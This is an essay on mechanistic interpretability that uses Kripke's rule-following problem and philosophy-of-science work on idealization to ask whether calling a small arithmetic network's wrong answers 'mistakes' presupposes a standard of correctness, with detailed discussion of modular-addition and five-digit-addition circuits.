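# Idealization in circuit descriptions of neural networks, and whether it assumes a standard of correctness

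## The skeptic's question and the terms needed to ask it of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behavior by identifying which parts carry out which steps and how those steps lead to the output. Researchers in the field often study small networks that do arithmetic, because the right answers are easy to check. They describe the network as carrying out an exact procedure, such as adding two numbers column by column. But the network's internal values match that procedure only roughly, and some of its answers may be wrong. Calling the mismatch "noise" or a wrong answer a "mistake" assumes that the exact procedure is what the network really computes. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what could justify the same kind of assumption about people, and one can raise the same doubt about networks.

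*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzes a small network that adds five-digit numbers. The network handled sums like 45 + 55, where a carry passes through one column that adds up to nine, but did badly on sums like 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two such columns in a row. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) later put the network's accuracy at 99% and reported that it outputs 0901 for 555 + 446, which is 1001. More training on hard cases largely fixes the problem. The 2026 version of that paper covers 46 deeper networks trained with many extra examples of long carries and borrows, and 29 of them got fewer than ten questions wrong out of a million.

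Most people would say that the original network adds, and that its answer of 0901 for 555 + 446 is a mistake. But the network did not malfunction, since its internal settings determined that answer just as they determine its correct ones.

Quirke and Barez wrote out the network's procedure as pseudocode. For each column, the procedure adds the two digits. It adds one more if the column to the right sums to ten or more, or if that column sums to exactly nine and the next one to the right sums to ten or more. It looks no further than that, and keeps the last digit of the result. This gives 100 for 45 + 55, but 0 for 445 + 555. (The later paper describes the network's carrying as shorter still, which is why the network gives 0901 for 555 + 446; the 2023 pseudocode would give 0001.) The pseudocode defines a function of two numbers that is well defined and could be called short-carry addition.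 If the network computes this function, then 0 is the correct answer to 445 + 555. So what makes such an answer a mistake, and not the right value of a different function?

Researchers also describe the largest models as making mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked language models to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Two faults account for 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% from GPT-5 and 92.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. Either the model misaligns the digits of the two numbers, or it gets a carry wrong in a column that adds up to nine or ten. The misalignments follow a pattern that seems to come from the way the model's input is split into chunks of digits, while the carrying faults look like independent random failures. Bie and colleagues count both as mistakes, which seems fair because their prompt asked in English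 for A + B. The small network has no English instruction to settle what its plus sign stands for, and that is part of the dispute.

### Plus and quus

The philosophical version of the problem comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out, Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a function called quus:

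x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The skeptic agrees that it is wild to suggest she meant quus. But he says that if the suggestion is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he asks what that fact is.

Kripke separates two senses in which 125 is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, and it is the answer that fits what the speaker meant by "plus". The skeptic accepts the first and questions only the second. The same distinction applies to the network. Everyone agrees that 1001 is the sum of 555 and 446, but whether the network's output has to match that sum is an open question.

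The skeptic grants complete access to the facts about her mind and behavior, and claims that none of them settles the matter. So he isn't doubting her memory or anyone's ability to find things out. Such access is hypothetical for a person, but researchers nearly have it for a small network, because they can record every internal number and rerun the network on any input.

The skeptic wants a fact that picks out plus over quus and shows why 125 is the answer she *should* give, whatever she is going to say. In Kripke's words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, takes the core of this to be the familiar idea that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning also creates obligations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following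 and Intentionality* (2022) recounts. Conditions of correct use are enough here, so nobody has to believe that a network has duties. In what follows, a *correctness standard* is whatever makes one answer right and another wrong for a system, beyond what the system does.

The most discussed reply to the skeptic appeals to dispositions, meaning what a person would answer if someone asked. On this view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum. It is a tempting reply for networks, whose dispositions anyone can read off by running them. Kripke's skeptic has three complaints against it:

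- Finitude: a person's dispositions run out at numbers too large for her to take in, while addition goes on forever, so her dispositions fit functions that part from addition only beyond her reach.
- Error: someone may regularly forget to carry and answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fix what she means, then 28 is correct.
- Normativity: a disposition settles what someone will answer, which is a different matter from what she should answer.

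The complaint at issue here is about error. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes up the finite side of the argument. It treats a language model's training data as its finite history of use, and argues that success on any fixed set of tests leaves open how the model will go on. That worry is much weaker for a small network with a fixed number of input slots. The five-digit adder can receive 10 billion different questions, and a network that adds modulo 113 using cosines can receive only 12,769. Someone could run all of them, leaving no untried inputs on which another function could differ from addition. The error complaint would remain, because the complete list would contain both right and wrong answers, with nothing to mark which are which.

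### What is inside the network

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the *weights*. Its basic unit, the *neuron*, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple fixed function to it. The adder that Quirke and Barez studied is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and has a single layer. It receives an addition problem as a row of symbols. An *embedding* turns each symbol into a list of numbers, components called attention heads move information between positions in the row, and a block of neurons processes the result. The calculation ends with a score, or *logit*, for each possible next symbol. The network's answer is the symbol with the highest logit, and the *margin* is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest.

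Training sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values and changing them step by step to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Quirke and Barez used a standard loss. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the loss on a digit is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right digit. If p is 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, and if p is 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. Their five-digit adder finished training with an average loss of 0.009. With an average that low, the network could still do very badly on rare inputs, such as sums with long carries.

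Researchers test what a part contributes by removing it or overwriting its output and seeing what changes, a procedure called *ablation*. Quirke and Barez overwrote the adder's three attention heads, one at a time, with their average outputs. On sums that need no carrying, overwriting the third head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while overwriting either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They concluded that the third head adds the two digits of the column in question.

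Findings of this sort go into a *circuit description*, an account of which parts of a network carry out which steps of an algorithm. In Quirke and Barez's description, the third head supplies the sum of a middle digit's column without any carry, which has ten possible values. The second head registers whether the next column to the right sums to ten or more, exactly nine, or neither. The first head registers whether the column beyond that produces a carry. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and the block of neurons maps each one to a digit. Quirke and Barez claim this last step but had not confirmed it by experiment.

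*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) broadly defines a circuit as a learned subnetwork that implements a meaningful computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add that its parts must have well-defined causal roles in producing the network's behavior, which ablation is supposed to check. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes that both the outputs and every intermediate step of a circuit description should match those of the network as closely as possible.

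"As close as possible" allows some mismatch between the description and the network, and it is hard to see how a useful description could avoid that. A whole network could in principle be written as a single enormous formula that omits nothing, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out for large language models. But on its own, the formula would explain nothing about why the network behaves as it does. People can follow a circuit description because it leaves things out.

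### Two functions and two kinds of departure

The *target function*, f, is the function researchers attribute to the network in their description, for instance exact addition. The *realized function*, g, maps every input x to the answer to which the network gives the highest logit, even if that answer is wrong.

In an invented example, a network adds two-digit numbers. Its circuit description includes an internal quantity c, the carry from the units column, which ought to be exactly 0 or 1.

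| Input | c in the description | c in the network | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 34 | 0 | 0.04 | 46 | 46 |
| 25 + 13 | 0 | 0.11 | 38 | 38 |
| 27 + 15 | 1 | 0.97 | 42 | 42 |
| 38 + 26 | 1 | 0.88 | 64 | 64 |
| 19 + 19 | 1 | 0.42 | 38 | 28 |

Every row contains a *value departure*, a difference between an internal quantity and the one in the description. Four of the five don't change the answer. In the fourth row, c is off by 0.12, but the right digits still have the highest logits, and the only effect on the output scores might be a smaller margin. The last row is also an *output departure*, an input on which f and g give different answers, because c has dropped so far that the wrong tens digit has the highest logit.

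The *residual* is whatever the description leaves out, in this case the five differences in c and the answer 28. The term is deliberately neutral. Calling a residual *noise* adds the claim that it does not belong to the function the network computes.

The question is then this: may one say "this network computes f" when its weights realize g?

Saying that the network computes f is harmless if "computes f" is short for "agrees with f on nearly every input". The sentence is then a rough description of g, and the output 28 disagrees with f but is not yet an error. People who say that the network computes f *and got 19 + 19 wrong* are claiming more, because they are using f as the standard for judging the network.

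Closeness of fit cannot entitle them to do so. In the table, addition differs from the network's output once, while the function "addition, except that 19 + 19 is 28" matches it every time. For any network, g fits the behavior at least as well as any proposed f, so if we always chose the function with the best fit, no network could give a wrong answer.

Probing results do not by themselves show that the standard is inside the network. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a chosen quantity off a model's internal values. On three-digit addition, the probes recovered both the answer the model was going to give and the correct sum, even when the two differed. But a probe recovers the quantity its makers picked, and here they picked the sum, so the result does not establish that the model had the right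 answer and then made a mistake. Before treating the result as evidence for addition over some rival function, one would at least want to see a similar probe for the rival fail.

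## How a small network adds, and where the description departs from it

When a network makes no mistakes, we can study value departures separately from wrong answers. The best-studied case is a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network and worked out how it adds. Their description is exact, and they measured how closely the network follows it at each step.

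Addition modulo 113 is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The sum of 100 and 50 is 150, which is 113 + 37, so the answer is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It quickly learned the training questions but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to near 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The training included weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights toward zero. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks only memorized the training questions.

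### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm treats numbers as angles. Each number sets the position of a pointer, which turns by the same amount each time the number goes up by one and makes exactly k full turns in 113 steps. Because the pointer is back where it started after 113 steps, 150 and 37 put it in the same position, which is how the algorithm handles "modulo 113". The number k is the *frequency*, and the turn per step is w = 2πk/113. This network's five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These particular values seem to be an accident of training, since four other runs with the same setup produced three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

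The embedding turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the pointer's tip, and does the same for b. In the trained network's embedding, only six frequencies have a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five.

The attention heads and neurons then combine the two pointers into one that has turned by both angles. They do this with the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

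cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The identities require multiplying a function of a by a function of b. A transformer has no part that does exactly this, and the description fits the network least well at this step. Nanda and colleagues measured fit as the share of variance explained, which is 100% if a formula reproduces every value and 0% if it does no better than always predicting the average. They approximated each neuron's output with a combination of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency. This explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons.

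Later parts of the network take weighted sums of neurons as input, so no single neuron has to represent cos(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues found ten such sums, or directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each key frequency. The matching trigonometric function explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each.

Next, the network compares the combined pointer with the pointer for every possible answer c:

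cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is 1 when the pointers coincide, which happens only if c is the right answer. For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the step needs only weighted sums, which neural networks can do exactly. Accordingly, ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce the table of weights from neurons to logits with a residual under 0.55% of the table's overall size.

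The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies, and the network outputs the c with the highest logit. This formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Because variance is an average of squares, the formula's typical error is still about 22% (√0.05) of the logits' standard deviation.

The published measurements show what one of the departures looks like. At frequency 52 the identity for the cosine needs its two products to have equal weight, but the network weights them 60.5 and 65.5. A little trigonometry turns this into

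60.5 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 65.5 sin(wa) sin(wb) = 63.0 cos(w(a + b)) − 2.5 cos(w(a − b))

The last term depends on the difference between the inputs, so pairs with the same sum get different values. For example, 100 + 50 and 31 + 6 both equal 37 modulo 113, and the exact term, 63.0 cos(w(a + b)), is 62.1 for both. The network's two main terms give 59.6 for the first pair and 64.6 for the second. The last term accounts for less than a tenth of the unexplained variance in that direction, and smaller terms account for the rest.

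### Replacing the real values with the ideal ones

A good fit doesn't show that the fitted part produces the answers, since the small leftover could also matter. So Nanda and colleagues overwrote parts of the network with the values the description assigns to them, and measured the loss on the test questions again.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons follow their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
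| Only the ten directions pass from neurons to logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits keep only the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Neurons keep only their cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The weighted sum of cosines replaces the logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Everything except the ten directions passes from neurons to logits | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. The loss in the last row is higher, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance, and the residual can't do the addition by itself.

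Most of the other changes lower the loss. Restricting the neurons to the ideal terms lowers it by 77%, and replacing the logits with the ideal formula lowers it by about 80%. Nanda and colleagues say that these changes improve performance. That already takes addition as the standard, because a lower loss means more probability on the correct sum. The effect is also tiny in absolute terms. The average probability on the right answer goes from about 0.9999998 to 0.99999995, and no test answer changes. The ideal formula also isn't wholly independent of the network, since Nanda and colleagues chose its five weights to fit the network's logits. Still, five weights were enough to replace 113 logits on each of 12,769 questions, which would be very unlikely if the network worked some other way.

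The description also leaves out something that lowers the loss, a skip connection that carries information around the neurons and straight to the logits. Cutting it raises the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, nearly four times the original, and leaves accuracy unchanged. Nanda and colleagues set it aside because the loss is still so small. So their description leaves out some things that slightly hurt the network's performance and others that slightly help it, but the answers are the same without them.

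### How much error the answer can absorb

A worked example shows why the answers are so stable. Suppose that all five cosines have equal weight. This is itself a simplification, since the real weights differ. For a = 100 and b = 50, each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(w₁₄(150 − c)) + cos(w₃₅(150 − c)) + cos(w₄₁(150 − c)) + cos(w₄₂(150 − c)) + cos(w₅₂(150 − c))

where w₁₄ is the turn per step at frequency 14, and so on. The table gives the five terms for the right answer and for two pairs of wrong ones.

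| Frequency | c = 37 | c = 29 or 45 | c = 21 or 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, 37 would outscore 29 and 45 by less than 0.002, so a tiny error could change the answer. Adding frequency 35 nearly cancels the scores of 29 and 45. With all five cosines included, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 21 and 53, at 2.59, which is 2.41 below the score for 37. If every score is off by less than half that margin, about 1.2, then 37 still scores highest, whatever pattern the errors follow.

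The same margin holds for all 12,769 questions, because the scores depend only on a + b − c. Unequal weights give a similar result. The network's own weights are roughly 44, 42, 45, 67 and 64. With these weights, scaled so that the right answer again scores 5, the runners-up become 15 and 59, and the margin is about 2.5.

If the scores in the example departed from the formula by the same proportion as the network's logits do, a typical error would be about 0.36, well below 1.2. But 0.36 is an average, so a few errors could still be large enough to change an answer.

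The test loss is too low for the network to have answered any test question incorrectly. If a wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that question is at least −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The test set has about 8,900 questions with an average loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so their losses add up to only about 0.002. This total also implies that on every test question, the network's logit for the right answer is at least 6 higher than for any other answer. Accuracy on the training questions had reached 100% long before the end of training, so the network almost certainly answers all 12,769 questions correctly.

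For this network, the target function f and the realized function g are the same, even though nearly every internal value differs from the one the description gives. Inexact values can produce an exact output function because the last step keeps only the position of the highest score. A list of differences in the internal values therefore doesn't show that f and g differ. The statement "this network adds modulo 113" is exactly true of its answers, although the network computes cos(w(a + b)) only approximately.

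The closeness of the fit also doesn't show whether a network makes mistakes. Nanda and colleagues trained another network on 80% of the questions, and the sum of cosines at its two key frequencies explained only 63.9% of the variance in its logits. Yet its test loss was again too low for a single wrong answer. They trained three others with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, in this case a fifth of them at a time. The formula fitted those logits better, explaining 71% to 74% of the variance, but the three networks averaged 99.7% accuracy over all the questions, or about 40 wrong answers each. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the formula fits these networks less well than most because they are "simply worse at the task". In networks like these, f and g do differ, and we have to ask what makes the 40 answers wrong.

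He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network, with no attention heads, to add modulo 23. Its neurons used ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. After training, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with other functions. The absolute value, the square and the fourth power each changed every internal value downstream, but accuracy stayed at 100%. With the cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level for 23 answers. So the answers depend on a fairly abstract property of the neurons' function: it must have a part that treats x and −x alike, which the cube lacks.

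He and colleagues also calculated the scores for an idealized version of this network, with squaring neurons spread perfectly evenly over all frequencies. The score is highest at x + y, but there are two smaller peaks at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer 8 scores 10.5, the answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all the others score −1 (in units that depend on the size of the weights). He and colleagues call this a "flawed indicator function" and prove that the right answer always scores highest. Whether the extra peaks count as a residual depends on which description one starts from. They are a residual if the description is "the score is high only at the sum", but He and colleagues' formula predicts them.

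### Approximation as part of the algorithm

More recent work includes some of the inexactness in the description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks trained on modular addition all run versions of one procedure, which they call the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*.

By the ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem, a number's positions on several smaller clocks determine its position on a large one, if the sizes of the smaller clocks share no factors and multiply to the size of the large one. On a clock with 91 = 7 × 13 hours, the numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that share the same position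 on one of the smaller clocks.

The number 113 is prime, so it has no smaller clocks of this kind. McCracken and colleagues replace the strict lists with looser ones they call *approximate cosets*, which contain numbers whose pointers are close together at a given frequency. At frequency 14, each step is 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps fall 1/113 of a turn short of a full circle. Numbers 8 apart are therefore neighbors, and the approximate coset around 37 includes 21, 29, 45 and 53. This is why those four answers did so well in the first row of the table above. At frequency 52, neighbors are 50 apart, so 37 is next to 87 and 100.

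Each frequency alone gives only weak evidence about the answer. In the worked example, each of the five cosines is positive for 57 of the 113 possible answers. But 37 is the only answer for which all five are positive, much as 91 is the only number on all the strict lists.

McCracken and colleagues at first expected networks to use the exact theorem where the modulus allows it, and networks that add modulo 66 do favor frequencies that divide 66. But these networks also used other frequencies, and the neurons at those frequencies behaved in much the same way. McCracken and colleagues then proved that a first-layer neuron with a purely wave-shaped input is active only on an approximate coset. To test whether real neurons match this description, they replaced the neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy mostly held up. The fit was better in wider networks, while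 narrower ones also have secondary frequencies.

They also proved a result about margins. Suppose that a network uses m frequencies picked at random for a clock with n hours, all with equal weight. The right answer then wins by more than δm with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where δ and ρ are between 0 and 1. With n = 113 and m = 5, this gives at least even odds of a margin above 0.85. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network do much better, at 2.41. The formula also implies that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n, and the numbers that McCracken and colleagues counted in trained networks grow at about that rate.

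The word "approximate" in the name refers to the difference between the classical theorem and the algorithm. A neuron that responds to 45 as well as 37 would count as failing to separate two numbers under the exact theorem, but as working correctly under the approximate version, where other frequencies separate them. Some inexactness therefore moves from the residual into the description. The new name doesn't remove the remaining difference between the algorithm's pure waves and the network's actual values, and the target function is still exact addition modulo n.

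The middle step of the original description is now in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of networks that add modulo 59. They found that at this stage most designs, including the one Nanda and colleagues used, add the coordinates of the two pointers' tips, giving cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), instead of turning one pointer by the other's angle. Earlier researchers had called this pattern the "pizza" and taken it for a separate algorithm. The length of the resulting arrow depends on how far apart a and b are, so pairs with the same sum don't land on the same point. In the paper's example networks, this pattern accounts for more than 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the combined pointer of the original account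 "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is compatible with the fits of 93% to 98%, because Nanda and colleagues measured those after the neurons' computation, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked just before it. But it means a description can predict every answer, pass the replacement tests and still be wrong about how the network gets from one step to the next.

The size of a residual also depends on which functions researchers try to fit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a network with the same design and settings to multiply modulo 113. Earlier studies of such networks had found a jumble of all frequencies. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons in Nguyen's network had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency either. Nguyen then relabeled each number from 1 to 112 with the exponent of 3 that produces it modulo 113. This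 turns multiplication into addition, as when 3 × 9 = 27 becomes 1 + 2 = 3. Under the new labels, 496 of the 512 neurons exceeded 85%, and the embedding had four clear key frequencies. The network itself, which had 100% accuracy on the test questions, had not changed, so most of the apparent noise came from comparing it with the wrong set of waves.

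## Approximation, idealization and noise

Physicists also use exact formulas for things that only roughly obey them, and philosophers of science have studied what such formulas mean. Their distinctions apply to the sentence "the MLP computes cos(w(a + b))", which researchers might write about the network that adds modulo 113. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a transformer's block of neurons. The fits of 93% to 98% show that the sentence isn't exactly true, and it can be read in more than one way.

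### Inexact descriptions and stand-ins

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates two things that scientists often run together. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the real system. An *idealization* is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. His example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a slightly resisting medium. Its speed after t seconds is

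v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. Early in the fall, the first term is nearly right by itself. If k is 0.1, the body is falling at 9.3 meters per second after one second, and gt gives 9.8. After ten seconds the body's speed is 62 and gt gives 98, so by then the formula is of little use.

The statement that the body falls at roughly gt is an approximation, and it describes only that body. But gt is also the exact speed of a different body, one falling in a vacuum. Using the body in the vacuum as a stand-in for the real one is an idealization.

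Every idealization contains an approximation, because one can drop the stand-in system and keep the formula that describes it. But an approximation can't always be turned into an idealization, since there may be no system that the formula describes exactly. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 0, but no sphere has a ratio of 0, because an infinitely large sphere is impossible. Similarly, if a neural network answers every question correctly, repeatedly multiplying all its logits by ten brings its loss ever closer to 0, but a loss of exactly 0 would require infinite logits. "The loss is zero" can therefore be a good approximation even though it doesn't describe any possible network.

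The sentence about the MLP can be read as an approximation or as an idealization. As an approximation, it means that certain weighted sums of the neurons' outputs are close to cos(w(a + b)). As an idealization, it refers to a second system, such as an abstract algorithm, that computes the cosines exactly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one common approach in the field in similar terms, as aligning a low-level model (the network) with a high-level model (a symbolic explanation). When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with their formula, they in effect built and ran part of the second system. Galileo could not do the same for falling bodies, because he could not produce a vacuum.

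Some researchers would object that the algorithm is in the network, not a stand-in for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. Norton's definition is partly compatible with this, since he allows the idealizing system to be a part of the real one. But no part of the addition network computes the cosine exactly, so whatever researchers extract from it is either an inexact cosine or one that they have made exact.

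Norton says that an error of 10% can be good in one setting and terrible in another, and simply assumes that each case has some standard for how inexact a description may be. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026), Luo and Chua add that a standard can depend on someone's purpose without being arbitrary. Their example is the common simplification sin θ = θ, which is off by about 0.005% at an angle of one degree and 0.5% at ten degrees. The purpose determines how much precision one needs, but the size of the error at a given angle doesn't depend on the purpose.

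All of these standards apply to descriptions, not to the things described. If the formula gt gives a falling body's speed with a 5% error, the formula is at fault. By the same reasoning, if "this network adds" is an approximation, the network's failure at 555 + 446 is a flaw in that sentence.

### Why simplify?

Norton's distinction is about what a description refers to. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, sorts idealizations by scientists' reasons for making them. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, keep these three kinds and stress that each has its own justification.

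*Galilean* idealization simplifies a problem to make it solvable, with the intention of restoring the details later. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats the molecules of a gas as points that exert no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation puts both omissions back:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a stands for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up. If both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. Luo and Chua explain that the full equation also shows when the ideal law is safe to use, which is at low pressure and high temperature.

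On a Galilean reading, "the MLP computes cos(w(a + b))" is a first approximation, to be corrected later. The measurements at frequency 52 look like the start of a series, with a main term of 63.0 cos(w(a + b)) and a correction of −2.5 cos(w(a − b)). Unlike the corrections for the falling body, which follow from a theory of resistance, the 2.5 comes from measuring a single trained network. The forum post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* comes close to the Galilean attitude in aiming to "fully understand how neural networks work", although it also counts simpler circuits as progress.

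According to Weisberg, Galilean idealization ultimately aims at a complete representation. Luo and Chua reply that physicists never have one, but can justify a model by showing that it comes close to a somewhat more realistic model, such as the van der Waals equation, which is itself an idealization. Neural networks are unusual because researchers do have the complete representation, namely the weights. Restoring every detail of the five-digit adder would only give back its realized function, g, which can't be used to identify any answer as a mistake.

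*Minimalist* idealization includes only the causes that make a difference to the effect in question, and it is meant to be permanent. The ideal gas law is an example of this too. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, give the closely related example of Boyle's law, under which a gas's pressure and volume vary inversely at a fixed temperature. A common derivation assumes that molecules never collide. They do, but in a thin gas the collisions don't affect this relation. Rohwer and Rice quote the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that the false assumption is a way of pointing out that collisions don't matter.

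Read this way, the sentence about the MLP means that the cosines produce the answers and that the departures from them make no difference. Much of the field seems to hold a similar view. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists two key assumptions of mechanistic interpretability: that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain its behavior, and that a sparse part of the network carries out that algorithm. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise presents circuits as a high-level abstraction that captures "critical computational patterns".

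The minimalist reading is the easiest to test, because one can remove the supposedly irrelevant parts and see what changes. The result depends on which effect one wants to explain. In the network that adds modulo 113, the departures from the ideal formula don't affect the answers, but they do affect the loss, which fell when the formula replaced the logits. The sentence is therefore a good minimalist account of the answers but not of the loss.

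The networks trained with dropout are a harder case because each gave about 40 wrong answers. On those questions, the network's answer differs from the ideal formula's, so something the formula leaves out made a difference. A minimalist may ignore the residual when explaining the other 12,700 or so answers, but not when explaining these. Minimalism is therefore a poor justification for dismissing departures in output as noise.

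Weisberg's remaining kind, *multiple-models* idealization, uses several incompatible models because no single one does everything well. Weather forecasters do this when they combine models with conflicting assumptions. A researcher might similarly treat a neuron as a smooth wave when predicting the size of the margin, and as an on-off detector for an approximate coset when working out which answers are still possible. Williams and colleagues defend such pluralism for networks, arguing that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts and that the best division depends on what researchers want to know. But some disagreements are about facts that don't depend on anyone's goals, such as whether the inputs to the neurons contain one combined pointer or the sum of two. The network's list of outputs also stays the same however many descriptions researchers use.

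Rohwer and Rice argue for a fourth kind of idealization, which shows how something could happen without describing any actual case. Their example is a biological model of fights between animals, with an infinite population and randomly paired opponents. It shows that natural selection acting on individuals could produce restraint. McCracken and colleagues' theorem about margins is somewhat similar, since it shows how a handful of frequencies could be enough, even if no trained network meets its assumptions exactly.

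### Pendulums, clocks and sums

None of these kinds of idealization implies that the real system has gone wrong when it departs from the ideal. In *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, Wayne describes Galileo's ideal pendulum, which swings without air resistance on a weightless wire that doesn't stretch. It swings forever, and the time per swing is proportional to the square root of the wire's length. Real pendulums slowly come to rest, and wide swings take longer than narrow ones. If a pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side, each swing takes about 0.8% longer than the law predicts, even without air.

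It also doesn't matter whether physicists can fully account for the departure. Galileo assumed that air resistance is proportional to speed, which allows the pendulum equation to be solved exactly. But for pendulums like his, part of the resistance grows with the square of the speed. Wayne says that physicists can then calculate the long-term motion only by adding an assumption based on observing pendulums rather than on the equation. He concludes that even Galileo's pendulum isn't a true Galilean idealization. That would be a problem for the theory of idealization, but it wouldn't mean that the pendulum is in error.

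If the same pendulum drives a clock whose gears were designed using the ideal law, the clock loses about 11 minutes a day. The pendulum moves as before, but now it is natural to say that something is wrong, because a clock is for telling the time.

People use the word "ideal" both for simplified descriptions and for standards that things can fail to meet. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, lists both the ideal gas and the perfectly just society as idealizations. Attraction between its molecules doesn't make a real gas defective, whereas an unjust society does fall short of a standard. The question is whether a network that departs from addition is more like the real gas or the unjust society.

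The definition of addition makes 1001 the only right answer to 555 + 446, but it doesn't imply that a network ought to produce that answer. Like the ideal pendulum law, which only describes how something moves, addition can serve as an ordinary physical idealization. When 50 milliliters of alcohol are mixed with 50 milliliters of water, the result is about 96 milliliters, because the molecules pack together more closely. "The volumes add up" is an approximation that is off by about 4%, and nobody thinks that the liquids made an error.

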